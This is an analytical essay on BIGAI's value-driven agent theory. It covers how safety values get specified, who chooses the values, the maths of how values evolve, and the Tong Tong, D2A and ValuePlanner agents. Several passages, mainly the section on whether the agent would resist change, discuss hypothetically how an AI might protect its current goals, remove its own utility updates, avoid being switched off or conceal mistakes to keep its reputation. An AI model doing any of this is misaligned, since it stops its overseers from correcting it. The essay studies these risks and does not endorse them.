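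Etiquette is harder because families have different ideas of what is polite. At one family's table a clean plate is a compliment to the cook, and at another it implies that the host didn't serve enough food. A robot that moves between these homes can't solve this just by changing the weight it gives etiquette. Its value function has to change too. Jin and Liu make a similar point using Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which holds that all cultures build on the same few moral foundations but express and rank them differently. BIGAI's agents could learn a separate etiquette function for each home, but then they would share the names of values across cultures more than the values themselves.

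A profile can also contain harmful prejudice, since its numbers can store a group's contempt for its neighbours in the same way as its taste in food. In *The Philosophical Challenge That the Alignment Problem Poses to DeepSeek*, the philosopher Xu wants AI systems to filter out such prejudice but keep the prior judgements that reflect cultural diversity. He proposes to distinguish the two by how an agent holds a judgement, whatever its content. He counts a prior judgement as a prejudice if the agent clings to it despite striking counterexamples.

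The test works for beliefs. Honest villagers can refute the belief that "people from that village steal", and an agent that meets dozens of them without changing its mind has a prejudice. The test is much less useful for preferences, which are what the profile stores, because no counterexample can refute a plain dislike of foreigners, any more than it can refute a fondness for big family dinners.

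### What "keep people safe" leaves open

Suppose the designers agree that a household robot should keep people safe. They have named a dimension of value, but the robot can't use it yet.

The builder first needs a way to measure safety. Injuries per year are easy to count, but the count rises only after someone is hurt. The chance of an injury in the next hour gives some warning, but by that measure a toddler is safest strapped into a high chair all day, because the harm this does to her takes months to appear. The builder also has to decide whose injuries count, including whether a burglar's do, and whether the robot is responsible for accidents that it merely failed to prevent.

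The robot also needs a scale for comparing harms. If a broken hip counts as a hundred bruises, the robot will accept ninety-nine bruises to prevent one broken hip, which is perhaps acceptable. Death is harder to place on the scale. If it counts as any finite number of bruises, enough bruises will outweigh it. If it counts as infinitely bad, the smallest chance of death outweighs everything else, and the robot will never let the family leave the house.

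Even with a measure and a scale, safety needs a weight against other values. Peng and colleagues suggest a high one, but it's easy to construct a household where no weight will do. Count a serious injury as a loss of 100. A grandfather wants to walk to the shop, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious fall. That is an expected loss of 0.01, and the walk would give him a pleasure of 0.2. A toddler wants to play with the scissors, with a 1 in 2,500 chance of a serious cut. That is an expected loss of 0.04, and since toddlers want things very badly, say the pleasure is 1. If w is the weight on safety and pleasure has a weight of 1, the right decisions require:

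let the grandfather go: 0.01w < 0.2, so w < 20

refuse the scissors: 0.04w > 1, so w > 25

No value of w satisfies both. With w at 30, the robot won't hand over the scissors, but it also blocks the front door when the grandfather puts on his coat. With w at 15, it lets him go but also hands over the scissors. The numbers are made up, but the difficulty doesn't depend on them. The grandfather understands the risk and is entitled to take it, and neither safety nor pleasure measures this. The builder has to add another dimension, such as respect for an adult's own decisions, or a separate rule about consent.

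Finally, the robot needs a default for cases that nobody foresaw. Stopping to ask a person is sensible when a strange parcel is on the doorstep, but terrible when the only adult in the house has collapsed. Peng and colleagues expect self-driven agents to cover more of these corner cases as they explore and receive feedback, but a robot may get only one chance to learn how to handle a gas leak.

Most of this work is not unique to BIGAI, since anyone who wants to specify safety for a machine has to do it. After psychology has supplied the names of the values, the builder still has to set the measure, the scale, the weight and the default. Each of these involves a moral choice, and a builder who doesn't make it deliberately still makes it by accident.

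### A selfish person has the same dimensions

Peng and colleagues argue that because the agent has the same fundamental dimensions of value as people, it can learn human preferences and so align with them. But selfish people have these dimensions too, since they also enjoy food, worry about their reputation and care about their own children.

Human values also tend to concern the person who holds them. The "safety" in V₀ is the individual's own safety, which He and colleagues list with health and satiety as things people pursue for their own benefit. If a designer copies that value into a robot without changing whose safety it refers to, the robot will protect itself. The "human safety" that Peng and colleagues want the robot to rate highly is a different value, because it concerns the safety of others. The closest value to it in the tiers is probably responsibility, in V₊.

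For each entry on the list, the designer has to decide whether the robot should want it for itself or for the people around it. The claim that agent and human share the same dimensions doesn't settle this. It makes little sense for a robot to want satiety for itself. Some concern for its own safety is useful, since a robot damaged in a fall can't help anyone, but too much gives it a motive to avoid the person who comes to switch it off.

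BIGAI replies that shared dimensions let the agent learn what people prefer through "limited interactions", as Peng and colleagues put it. A rough calculation shows how large this advantage is. Suppose that a grandmother's choices depend on comfort and privacy, and that the robot already knows how every situation in the house affects each of them. It then has to learn only one number, the weight she gives comfort relative to privacy. A well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the range in which that number can lie, so ten answers are enough to determine it to about one part in a thousand. A robot that did not know what she cared about, and had to learn her ranking of a hundred situations as a bare list, would need at least 525 answers, because a hundred situations can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. Real people give inconsistent answers, which raises both figures, but the first robot would still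 need far fewer answers than the second.

The robot can learn a person's values correctly from few interactions only if its list of possible values is right. Suppose the list includes comfort and safety but not privacy, and the grandmother refuses the robot's help in the bath. The robot can explain her refusal only by concluding that she doesn't care much about safety. After very few interactions, it has learned something false and may stop reminding her to take her pills.

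Even if the list is complete and the robot knows exactly what she wants, it still needs a reason to help her get it. Fraudsters are often excellent at working out an old woman's preferences from a short conversation, and they use what they learn to take her savings. The agent needs a value of its own that goes up when she is better off and is strong enough to outweigh its other values. Such a value doesn't follow from the shared dimensions, but Peng and colleagues could add one, and the high value they assign to human safety is a step in that direction.

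### From what moves people to what should move a machine

One of Schwartz's ten types of values is power, meaning status and control over people and resources. The list would be an incomplete description of human beings without it, but hardly anybody would want it in a household robot. A builder who starts from psychology therefore has to leave out some of the values, and Schwartz's theory gives no guidance on which ones.

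In a review partly funded by a grant from the State Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence, Jin and Liu acknowledge that psychology describes the preferences people actually have and can't replace ethical argument about which values are justified. One of their examples is the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people in more than 200 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. On average, participants preferred to save people of higher social status, which would be an appalling rule to build into a car.

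Jin and Liu still think that psychology should inform the choice of values. Research can establish which values people hold almost everywhere and which ones tend to be neglected in a particular setting. This seems right. In a home full of cameras and microphones, privacy is an obvious value to overlook, and residents would probably raise it in a survey before the engineers did.

They also want AI systems to copy the mixture of motives behind human kindness. Research they cite finds at least four: empathy, moral conviction, concern for one's reputation and the expectation of a favour in return. With several motives, a system's good conduct wouldn't depend on a single outside reward. But some of these motives work well in people only because other people are around. Concern for reputation, which He and colleagues include in V₊, gives the robot no reason to look after the baby when the parents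 are out, and may even give it a reason to conceal a mistake. Empathy doesn't have this weakness, so choosing among these motives looks better than copying them all.

### Whose values decide

Peng and colleagues want the agent to follow the values of human society and not those of "specific individuals or organizations". They propose to achieve this with separate systems that regulate the agent. But those systems will also be built and run by a specific organisation with views of its own.

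Xu points out that the human behaviour machines are supposed to match already contains disagreements between groups over values. In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a survey of alignment for systems of language-model agents, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) conclude that no unified framework of values exists, because cultures and uses differ too much. They instead propose a hierarchy with universal human values at the top, followed by the values of nations and industries, and then those of single organisations. Each level constrains the ones below it.

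BIGAI's highest tier, V₊₊, is less specific than this hierarchy. It groups family, community and nation together and has no separate place for humanity. Zeng and colleagues would let a universal value overrule a national one, whereas in the (C, U, V) framework the outcome would depend on the agent profile. However, they set aside the values of individuals, such as a grandmother's wish to be left alone in the bath. They take the perspective of developers and regulators, and argue that starting from stated principles makes the system easier to control and its governance more legitimate.

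He and colleagues name democracy, civilization and the rule of law as the values for society. These need at least as much specification as safety did, though few people would object to the words. If a family pays its cleaner in cash, off the books, a robot that values the rule of law might report the family to the tax office. A robot that puts more weight on privacy will keep quiet, and one with a strong sense of responsibility might worry mainly about the cleaner's pension. The rule of law is in a higher tier than privacy, but the tiers aren't a rule for settling conflicts. "Democracy" is even less specific. The designer would have to say whether it increases when people vote, when they can criticise the government without fear, or when officials consult them before a decision, and governments disagree about this.

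Governments also have an interest in which values the agent is given and who chooses them, and BIGAI depends on a government. *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the institute's sponsors regard it as a key element in global competition. In addressing state bodies, Zhu has compared its strategic importance to that of "two bombs, one satellite", China's programmes for nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. CSET's analysts add that China's pursuit of AGI, alongside that of American and British companies, raises concerns about safety and national security.

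Zhu openly connects the technology with Chinese thought. In *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview for the state-run outlet Economic View, Yuan (2025) quotes him as wanting to "create world-class technology through Chinese thought". Zhu presents value-driven agents as part of a path that China should choose for itself, and he hopes large simulators of society will help explore forms of government suited to the country's conditions. He also sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national political advisory body.

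This evidence shows that the state has a stake in BIGAI and that BIGAI's director wants the work to be distinctively Chinese. It doesn't show that any official has chosen or removed an entry in V, and CSET doesn't claim that one has. The lower levels draw largely on Western psychology, which fits poorly with the idea that the state dictated the list. If the state does come to influence the values, it will most likely do so in V₊₊, because the entries there concern how people are governed. That influence might not be visible in the list, since two robots with "democracy" in V₊₊ could behave quite differently depending on who wrote the function behind the word.

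Jin and Liu write that designers and experts can't decide in advance, by themselves, which values an AI system should have, and that the choice requires negotiation and testing in society. For BIGAI's agents, somebody would then have to decide who takes part, how to protect a minority that loses the argument, and how a family can challenge a value function already in use in its home. Neither Peng and colleagues nor He and colleagues propose a procedure for this.

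## How the agent's values change as it learns

In the theory of He and colleagues, V grows with experience, so they don't expect the agent to keep to its first list of values, whoever draws it up. An agent begins with only the self-interested V₀ values. It then adds the V₊ values and later the V₊₊ values, each once it has satisfied the level below well enough.

An agent that gains new values needs new skills to act on them. A robot that cares only about its own condition can manage with seeing, moving and basic language, which He and colleagues call U₀. If it comes to value its reputation, it has to estimate what other people intend and feel (U₊), and its parse graph has to include people's states of mind as well as physical objects. It also gains new tasks, and might apologise for a broken plate, for example, which would be pointless if it didn't care what anyone thought of it. The highest-level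 values, such as the rule of law, require the skills of dealing with whole communities (U₊₊).

An agent can expand its values from within as well as by imitating experienced agents. He and colleagues don't explain how expansion from within works, and they don't specify how well an agent must meet its lower needs before the next level becomes available.

The order of the levels raises a safety concern. Small children are selfish but weak, whereas a robot that developed in the same order could be strong and skilled while it still cared only about itself. Giving human safety a high value from the start, as Peng and colleagues propose, would avoid this but break the order.

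The word "evolve" also covers several kinds of change. A robot may give comfort more weight than before, count new things as comfort, or acquire a value that no designer gave it, such as loyalty to a nation. A designer might accept the first change but want to forbid the last.

### The stopping problem

He and colleagues call the question of where this growth ends the "stopping problem", after the halting problem in computing, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this for every program, but He and colleagues prove no comparable result about agents. They ask under what conditions C, U and V stop changing, and what state that leaves the agent in. They define each of the three as converging if it approaches a fixed limit over time.

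An earlier version of the question appears in *Communicative Learning*, a 2023 paper by Luyao Yuan and Zhu about a teacher and a student. Ideally, the lesson ends when the two agree on something true. But an agent can also stop learning for bad reasons: the teacher believes the student has understood, the student complacently thinks there is nothing left to learn, or the two can't find common ground.

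He and colleagues use monkeys to illustrate the possible endings. A monkey's skills converge when it reaches the limits of its brain or body. It can learn to climb and gather fruit, but it can't learn to fly, however useful that would be, because it has no wings. Its values converge when it sees no point in learning more. Most monkeys that can feed themselves and reproduce stop there, which the paper calls "lying flat", a Chinese expression for giving up striving. A few want mates or territory badly enough to learn to fight, and may eventually challenge the alpha. C, the monkey's cognitive architecture, converges when it can't find any higher value to select or new action to try.

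The last ending isn't really separate from a limit in U or V. In the example, C has nothing left to organise because the monkey has mastered every skill it can or achieved every value it can.

The same endings can apply to a population. In a group of monkeys, none can fly, so the group's skills have a limit. The monkeys could physically make fire by rubbing sticks together, but He and colleagues argue that they don't see the value of doing so, and treat this as a limit on V. However, part of the problem is that the monkeys can't foresee that rubbing sticks together produces fire, and understanding cause and effect belongs to U. The monkeys probably want warmth already, but a designer who treated this as a problem of values would try to make them want it.

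For a population, convergence means that the distribution of skills and values stabilizes, though individuals can still change. If one robot in a fleet becomes more careful while another becomes more careless, the distribution stays the same, but the family with the careless robot is worse off.

### Skills and values as two numbers

He and colleagues describe the agent's development with a differential equation:

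d(C, U, V)/dt = Evo(C, U, V, t)

Evo gives the direction and speed of change for each state of the agent at each time t. It could be almost any rule, so the equation alone predicts very little. The paper works through three simple choices of Evo but doesn't fit any of them to a real agent.

An equation like this moves a point in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. It can't add dimensions, which is what expanding V is supposed to mean. One solution is to include every possible value from the start and set most of them to zero. He et al. do something similar with U, where an agent activates only a few of its potential skills. But then somebody has to list in advance every value the agent could ever develop.

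In the linear case, each quantity changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of all the quantities. A matrix A holds the weights:

d(C, U, V)/dt = A(C, U, V)

The state at time t is the starting state multiplied by e^(At). The model requires A to be symmetric, so U affects V exactly as strongly as V affects U. The state can then be split into components that don't affect each other. Each component has a growth rate λ, its eigenvalue, and is multiplied by e^(λt) over a time t.

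To see this at work, leave out C and treat U and V as single numbers. Let V be how much a robot values good cooking and U how well it cooks. It starts out keen but incompetent, with V = 2 and U = 0, and develops according to

dU/dt = −U + 0.5V

dV/dt = 0.5U − V

Skill and enthusiasm each fade if left alone, and each strengthens the other. The rows of the matrix are (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, −1), and its eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5. At first the robot's enthusiasm makes it learn, and U climbs to about 0.38. But fading is stronger than mutual support, so both numbers eventually shrink to zero. Stronger mutual support changes the outcome:

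| Rows of A | Eigenvalues | U and V at t = 1 | U and V at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.5), (0.5, −1) | −0.5, −1.5 | 0.38, 0.83 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| (−1, 1), (1, −1) | 0, −2 | 0.86, 1.14 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| (−1, 2), (2, −1) | 1, −3 | 2.67, 2.77 | 148, 148 |

With the strongest support, both numbers grow without limit. (The starting point matters a little here. If U and V started as exact opposites, such as 1 and −1, they would still shrink to zero.)

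He and colleagues conclude that the system converges if every eigenvalue is negative and diverges if any is zero or positive. The middle row of the table is a counterexample, because it has a zero eigenvalue and both numbers settle at 1. A component with a zero eigenvalue stays constant. *Dissecting the Diffusion Process in Linear Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a closely related system. Yisen Wang co-wrote both that paper and the (C, U, V) paper.

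The paper also describes a periodic case, in which the eigenvalues are complex and the agent cycles. This can't happen with the matrices in question, because they are real and symmetric and so have only real eigenvalues. A cycle requires a nonsymmetric matrix. For example, if dU/dt = V and dV/dt = −U, skill and enthusiasm rise and fall forever.

Convergence also doesn't mean that the final values are good. In the top row of the table, the robot converges by losing all its skill and interest. If U and V instead measured distances from some other resting point, the same matrix would take the agent there. The eigenvalues would still be −0.5 and −1.5 whether that point represented a high regard for human safety or none at all.

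### Values that mix

The second choice of Evo is diffusion on a graph, a set of points with links between them:

d(C, U, V)/dt = −L(C, U, V)

L encodes the links between quantities. Linked quantities move toward each other, as heat spreads from a warm object to a cold one. *From Continuous Dynamics to Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes this process as averaging among neighbours. The middle row of the table is the smallest example, with one link between U and V.

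He and colleagues ask how accurately a computer can follow this process up to a time T if it takes K equal steps. They prove that

error ≤ (T × ‖L‖ × ‖start‖ / 2K) × (e^(T‖L‖) − 1)

where ‖start‖ is the size of the starting state and ‖L‖ is the most that L can stretch any state. In the two-number example both equal 2. For T = 1 and ten steps, the formula guarantees an error of at most 1.28, while the actual error is about 0.04. A hundred steps reduce both figures about tenfold.

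The result is correct, but it bounds a simulation's error only up to a chosen time, so it doesn't help with the stopping problem, which is about what happens in the long run. For T = 10 and a hundred steps, the bound on the error is about 97 million, although the actual error is practically zero. Wang and colleagues had proved the same bound for graph convolutional networks, which classify items in a network partly based on their neighbours.

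More importantly for an agent's values, Wang and colleagues also warn that items become indistinguishable if such a program mixes information between neighbours for too long. On one standard dataset, they got the best results by stopping at time 5.3. If an agent has five values, all equally linked, with human safety at 10 and the other four at 0, diffusion brings all five to 2. The system has then converged, but human safety no longer has the priority its designers gave it.

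### Sliding downhill

In the third choice of Evo, the agent moves downhill on a landscape:

d(C, U, V)/dt = −∇F(C, U, V)

F is an "energy" that gives the height at each point, and ∇F points in the direction of steepest ascent. When the system moves along −∇F, dF/dt = −‖∇F‖², so F never rises. If F also has a lower bound, it converges to a limit.

The agent itself doesn't have to settle, as He and colleagues point out. For instance, if F = e^(−V) and V starts at 0, then V = ln(1 + t), which grows without limit while F falls toward zero.

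The theory doesn't specify what F stands for. One natural candidate is the gap between what an agent wants and what it can do, F = (V − U)²/2. Moving downhill on this F gives the middle row of the table, where V falls from 2 to 1 while U rises from 0 to 1. The robot closes half the gap by learning and the other half by wanting less. That may be a sensible compromise in cooking, but if V is how much the robot values a child's safety, it has responded to its failures partly by valuing that safety less.

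Symmetric linear systems and ordinary graph diffusion also always move downhill in this way. None of the paper's three examples can represent an agent whose priorities cycle, such as one that wants company after a quiet week and quiet after a week of guests, because returning to its earlier priorities would require moving back uphill.

He and colleagues also make a claim about speed, using the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz condition. Near a resting point with height F*, this requires

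‖∇F‖ ≥ μ(F − F*)^θ

for some positive constant μ and an exponent θ that is at least 0 and less than 1. In words, the slope can't become too gentle while there is still some way to fall. They conclude that F approaches F* exponentially fast, but this doesn't follow for every exponent. It holds when θ is ½, and with a smaller θ the agent arrives even sooner. Above ½, exponential speed is no longer guaranteed.

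For example, on the landscape F = V², where θ is ½, an agent that starts at V = 1 reaches about 0.000000002 by t = 10, while on F = V⁴, where θ is ¾, it reaches only 0.11. *Solving nonconvex optimization problems via a second order dynamical system* (2025) gives a similar division for a related type of equation, with only polynomial rates when the exponent is above ½. Exponents above ½ also occur in practice. In *Computing Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz exponents via composition and symmetry*, Josz and Ouyang (2026) find an exponent of ¾ in some cases of matrix sensing, where a program reconstructs a table of numbers from limited measurements.

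A short test might find an agent's values stable while they are still changing slowly. With F = V⁴, for example, V falls by two-thirds between t = 10 and t = 100, but it changes little over any short interval in that period.

### Leaving a saddle point

The last result concerns saddle points, which are like mountain passes, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. He and colleagues take two agents that start near such a point, a tiny distance apart in the direction where the ground curves down most. They claim that at least one will leave the area, because the distance between the agents keeps growing and they can't both stay in a small space.

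The claim holds for a small enough area, but the printed proof follows the two agents for too short a time and guarantees only that the gap between them ends up at least about two-thirds of its original size. *Sharp Analysis for Nonconvex SGD Escaping from Saddle Points* (2019), which shares an author with the (C, U, V) paper, follows its pair for longer and adds random noise. Each round then gives at least a 30% chance of escape, so the chance of still being stuck after ten rounds is below 3%. He and colleagues motivate their version by the fuzziness of value feedback, but their equation contains no noise, so an agent that starts exactly at the saddle point can stay there forever.

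Leaving the saddle may also lead somewhere bad. Take

F = U²/2 + (V² − 1)²/4

and let V be the robot's attitude to the neighbours, with positive numbers for goodwill and negative ones for ill will. There is a saddle point at U = 0, V = 0 and a valley on each side, at V = 1 and V = −1. If V starts at 0.01, it rises to about 0.996 by t = 7. If it starts at −0.01, it ends up just as close to −1. Both valleys are equally deep and equally stable. He and colleagues want the dynamics to reach "meaningful and stable solutions", but the mathematics deals only with stability.

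### Values set in advance and values that grow

He and colleagues recommend "predefining clear values and principles", yet in the same paper they want the agent's values to change as it learns. Designers could reconcile these positions by setting only the starting values, but then they would know what the agent values only before it starts learning. They could also fix some values and let the rest change. He and colleagues don't choose between these options, and Evo applies to all of V.

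Growth in an agent's values could also weaken BIGAI's main argument for alignment, which is that agents can learn what people want because they share people's dimensions of value. He and colleagues leave open whether a community of intelligent agents might develop a larger (C, U, V) space than humans have. If an agent acquired values that no human shares, people would find it harder to understand what it wanted and why.

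Growth is also hard to tell from value drift. A robot that cared only about the family's baby and now cares about the neighbours' baby too has presumably grown. But if a robot stops hurrying to every cry, it may have learned to recognise false alarms, or it may care less. Its designers can't find out which by asking whether it approves of the change, because a robot whose values have drifted will judge the change by its new values.

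### Would the agent resist the change?

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable agent will tend to protect its present goals. For example, an agent that wants to keep a toddler safe can expect the toddler to be less safe if the agent stops wanting this. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, even if nobody gave it a desire to keep its goals the same.

Whether the argument applies depends on how the agent judges its future, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of agent. A robot that values only the toddler's safety might have the chance to switch to valuing only tidiness. It expects to achieve 8 points of safety if it keeps its values, or 2 points of safety and 10 of tidiness if it switches.

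- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the values it will have then. It compares 8 with 10 and switches.
- A "realistic" agent foresees the change but judges it by its present values. It compares 8 with 2 and refuses.
- An "ignorant" agent also uses its present values but doesn't foresee that its actions could change them. It may switch by accident.

The (C, U, V) agent seems closest to the ignorant agent. It looks for future scenes that would raise its currently selected values, and its planning formulas don't forecast how V itself will change. Such an agent wouldn't resist new values or value drift.

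This could change as the agent develops, since He and colleagues want it to understand its own skills and values. With that understanding, it may be able to foresee that a lesson in responsibility will make it less comfortable. If it values comfort now, it has a reason to skip the lesson. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard describes an agent that is designed to update its utility function regularly, but works out that removing the updates would better serve its present function. The agent might still accept a new value that served its old ones, such as a good reputation if that led to better treatment.

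Resistance to change is useful only once the agent's values are right, because it also makes errors in them harder to correct. Designers would therefore want the agent to stay open to change while they are correcting its values and to resist change afterwards. Someone has to decide when the correction is finished, and the stopping problem doesn't help with that decision, because an agent's values can stop changing while they are still wrong.

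### When the concepts change

Learning can also disrupt an agent's values without anyone altering them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. If so, the agent has to reinterpret the goal before it can plan.

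This applies to BIGAI's agents because the effect of a scene on their values depends on the scene's parse graph, which changes as they learn. Suppose a robot values cleanliness, and its graph contains only visible dirt until it learns about bacteria. It has wiped a chopping board with a cloth used on raw chicken, and the board looks spotless. The robot's old value function was never defined for bacteria, so it doesn't determine whether the board is clean. The robot could keep judging by visible dirt and make the family ill, or it could count every microbe as dirt and never finish cleaning.

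For safety, the difficult concepts are "person" and "harm". A robot that learns to represent people's feelings has to decide whether humiliation is a harm. Whether it keeps the old meaning of "harm" or adopts a new one, it could depart from what the designers wanted. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for such cases.

Hibbard offers a partial answer in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Designers can write a description of the things they care about, which the agent matches to objects in whatever model it learns. The description stays fixed while the model improves. This would help the robot keep recognising people after it revises its model of the world, but if the description also fits a life-size doll, the robot will protect the doll too.

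### Holding the safety values fixed

Leaving aside external limits, the obvious way to protect a safety value S is to prevent learning from changing it, so that dS/dt = 0.

If nothing can change a value S, then S can't guide the agent's growth. In the linear case, the row of A for S must contain only zeros. Since A is symmetric, the column for S contains only zeros too, so S has no effect on how anything else develops. In the downhill case, F can't depend on S, so S can't affect the slope in any other direction.

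The general equation allows influence in one direction only. Let P be the robot's patience with children:

dS/dt = 0

dP/dt = S − P

Here patience moves toward the level of the safety value, which stays fixed. The eigenvalues are 0 and −1. Under He and colleagues' rule for symmetric matrices, a zero eigenvalue would mean divergence, but here it corresponds to the safety value staying fixed.

Even if the weight of safety is fixed, its share of the total shrinks as the agent gains other values. Suppose that safety has a weight of 5 and that five other values have a weight of 1 each. Safety then has half the total weight. After the agent gains ten more values of weight 1, safety has only a quarter, and a combination of minor benefits can outweigh it. To prevent this, the designers would have to let safety's weight grow as values are added or give it some form of priority.

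A frozen safety function would also need a rule for new concepts, since it doesn't cover things missing from the old parse graph. One option is to have a human approve any change in what counts as a person or an injury. The robot could keep learning about the world while it waited for an answer, but it would need a cautious way to act until then.

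## Agents built to act on their own values

BIGAI's best-known attempt at a value-driven agent is Tong Tong, a virtual girl who looks three or four years old and acts in a simulated world. BIGAI first showed Tong Tong to the public in January 2024. According to the South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*, visitors to the exhibition could interact with it. After its developers programmed it to like tidiness, it straightened a crooked picture frame, finding a stool if the frame was too high. When someone spilled milk, it looked for a towel and cleaned up. Xinhua (2024) described a video of the milk scene shown at a technology forum in Beijing that April.

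The scene fits BIGAI's theory well. Tong Tong has a value (tidiness) and skills (recognising milk, fetching a towel), and nobody assigned it the task. But a simple rule, "if there is milk on the table, get a towel", would look the same to a visitor. The stool is slightly better evidence because it suggests the agent can plan around an obstacle, but that concerns its skills, not its values. A better test of the value would be a kind of mess the programmers had not prepared for. They could also turn the preference down and see whether Tong Tong walks past the milk.

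The South China Morning Post treated the cleaning as a sign that Tong Tong can interpret human intentions. But an agent that simply likes tidy tables would also wipe up the milk, without considering what anyone intended. The two kinds of agent would act differently if a child were happily painting with the milk and wanted it left alone.

BIGAI said in a video that Tong Tong "has her own joy, anger and sorrow", and Zhu called the agent self-conscious in the abstract of his ICLR talk. The demonstrations don't support either claim, because an animated character can be programmed to frown and wiping a table isn't evidence of consciousness.

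Outsiders can't easily check what happens inside the agent. BIGAI said it trained Tong Tong with its own operating system, TongOS 2.0, and programming language, TongPL 2.0, as Yan (2024) reported in *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure*. A reader can't tell from these names whether the preference for tidiness is a value function, a hand-written rule or a sentence in a prompt. A feature on Tong Tong appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2025, but it was not independent reporting. BIGAI and the Peking University institute that Zhu heads supported the article, according to a note in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), which reprints it in Chinese and English.

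Zhu also said in the ICLR abstract that Tong Tong matches a child of three or four on the Tong test, which BIGAI designed. So far the public evidence for the agent's abilities seems to consist of demonstrations, interviews and this self-assessment, with no technical report, released code or test by outsiders.

### Desires that run down

Research papers on similar agents are easier to check, though they are only partly BIGAI's work. *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a "desire-driven autonomous agent", or D2A, that decides how to spend its day in a text-based world. Two of the five researchers list BIGAI as an affiliation, and the other three are at Peking University and the University of Hong Kong. The code is public in the GitHub repository *zfw1226/D2A*.

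When D2A lives alone indoors, it has eleven desires. Six are bodily: hunger, thirst, sleepiness, cleanliness, comfort and health. The others are safety, social connectivity, joy, passion and spiritual satisfaction. Each desire has a level from 0 to 10, which measures how satisfied it is, and a target level that depends on the agent's personality. For example, an agent named Alice has a target of 9 for social connectivity if she is "extremely sociable" and 7 if she is "slightly sociable". The starting levels are random.

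At the start of each step, every level has some chance of dropping by one point. If the chance is 0.3 for social connectivity, Alice loses an average of about three points over ten steps spent alone. The program then turns the levels into sentences, because language models often handle numbers badly. A language model, Llama 3.1-70B, uses these descriptions to propose several activities, predicts how each would affect the desires, and picks one. For example, Alice might phone a friend instead of taking a nap. The simulator's "Game Master", which controls the text world, then describes what happens, and the program updates the levels.

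D2A therefore implements the part of BIGAI's theory in which values generate tasks. The desires serve as V, and the targets are a simple agent profile. The skills in U are mostly missing, because an activity is only a line of text and D2A needs no physical skill to perform it.

D2A also differs from the hungry agent that He and colleagues describe, because it tries to bring each value to a target level, while their agent tries to raise its values. If Alice's target for social life is 7, she has no reason to pursue a 10. This is attractive for safety, since an agent that has enough of everything has no motive to acquire more. Without the random drops, D2A would have nothing left to do once it had reached all its targets.

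Wang and colleagues compared D2A with three other agents based on language models, ReAct, BabyAGI and LLMob, which work from a goal, a description of a character or both. A language model rewrote all the resulting days in one style. GPT-4o and human annotators then judged how natural, coherent and plausible the days were. If the chart of results is read in the way the text describes, D2A won about 85% of its comparisons with ReAct, 72% with LLMob and 66% with BabyAGI. (The chart's caption, taken literally, would have D2A losing.)

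The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because D2A received descriptions of its desires while the other agents received only a general goal. Some of D2A's advantage may come from being told that it was hungry or lonely, and a ReAct agent with the same information might have planned an equally plausible day.

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that D2A's desires are text in a prompt and not lasting deficits that the agent has to make up. This is only partly right, because the levels do last from one step to the next, and the gap between a level and its target is a deficit. However, the language model receives the deficit only as a description, and no formula makes it attend to the largest gap. The paper also points out that D2A doesn't learn from the results of its actions. If phoning a friend leaves Alice lonelier every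 time, her level of social connectivity may fall, but the way she chooses activities stays the same.

### Seven values and a symbolic planner

In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents like D2A, which react to falling levels, lack a good way of making choices such as whether to eat or clean first when they are hungry and the room is messy. Their agent, ValuePlanner, uses stable values based on Schwartz's theory. Four of its seven developers are at BIGAI, and the others are at Peking University and Tsinghua University. ValuePlanner runs in TongSim, a simulated home with 94 objects, including beds, lamps, apples and patches of dirt.

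Zhang and colleagues reduced Schwartz's ten values to seven. They kept hedonism, stimulation and achievement, and split security into care of the agent's body and order in its surroundings. They added "enrichment", which rewards doing everyday things with some ceremony, such as tidying a room before relaxing in it. They merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", or looking after the home. They dropped power, tradition and universalism because they saw no place for them in the daily life of one agent alone in a house.

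An agent's personality is a list of seven weights, **w**. Each action changes the seven values by some amounts, Δ**V**, and the agent tries to maximise the weighted total over the day:

ΔV = Σ **w** · Δ**V**ₜ

This is the same kind of weighted sum as in the example of the hungry agent and the crying baby, with seven values instead of two. ValuePlanner thus supplies a rule for trading off values, which the (C, U, V) formulas do not specify.

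The gains also depend on what has already happened. For instance, reading a book adds to enrichment only if the light is on, and wiping the same table for the tenth time adds almost nothing. These diminishing returns discourage the agent from collecting value by repeating one easy action.

ValuePlanner uses GPT-4.1 to reason about values. One copy proposes a list of subgoals, and a second critiques the list by checking whether another plan would produce more weighted value. The first copy then revises the list, and the process repeats for up to four rounds. Each subgoal must be a lasting fact about the home, such as a cup being full, so standing next to the fridge doesn't count. These subgoals resemble the target parse graph in the theory, although ValuePlanner receives a complete list of the objects and facts in the home, so it doesn't have to recognise anything by sight.

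A conventional program, Fast Downward, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the subgoal. It uses rules about when each action is possible, so it won't let the agent sit on something that isn't a seat. Zhang and colleagues regard a failed search as proof that the subgoal is unreachable, but they limit each search to fifteen seconds, and running out of time doesn't prove that no such sequence exists. After each success or failure, GPT-4.1 reviews the remaining subgoals and may combine some of them, for example so that the agent takes the milk out while it is already at the fridge.

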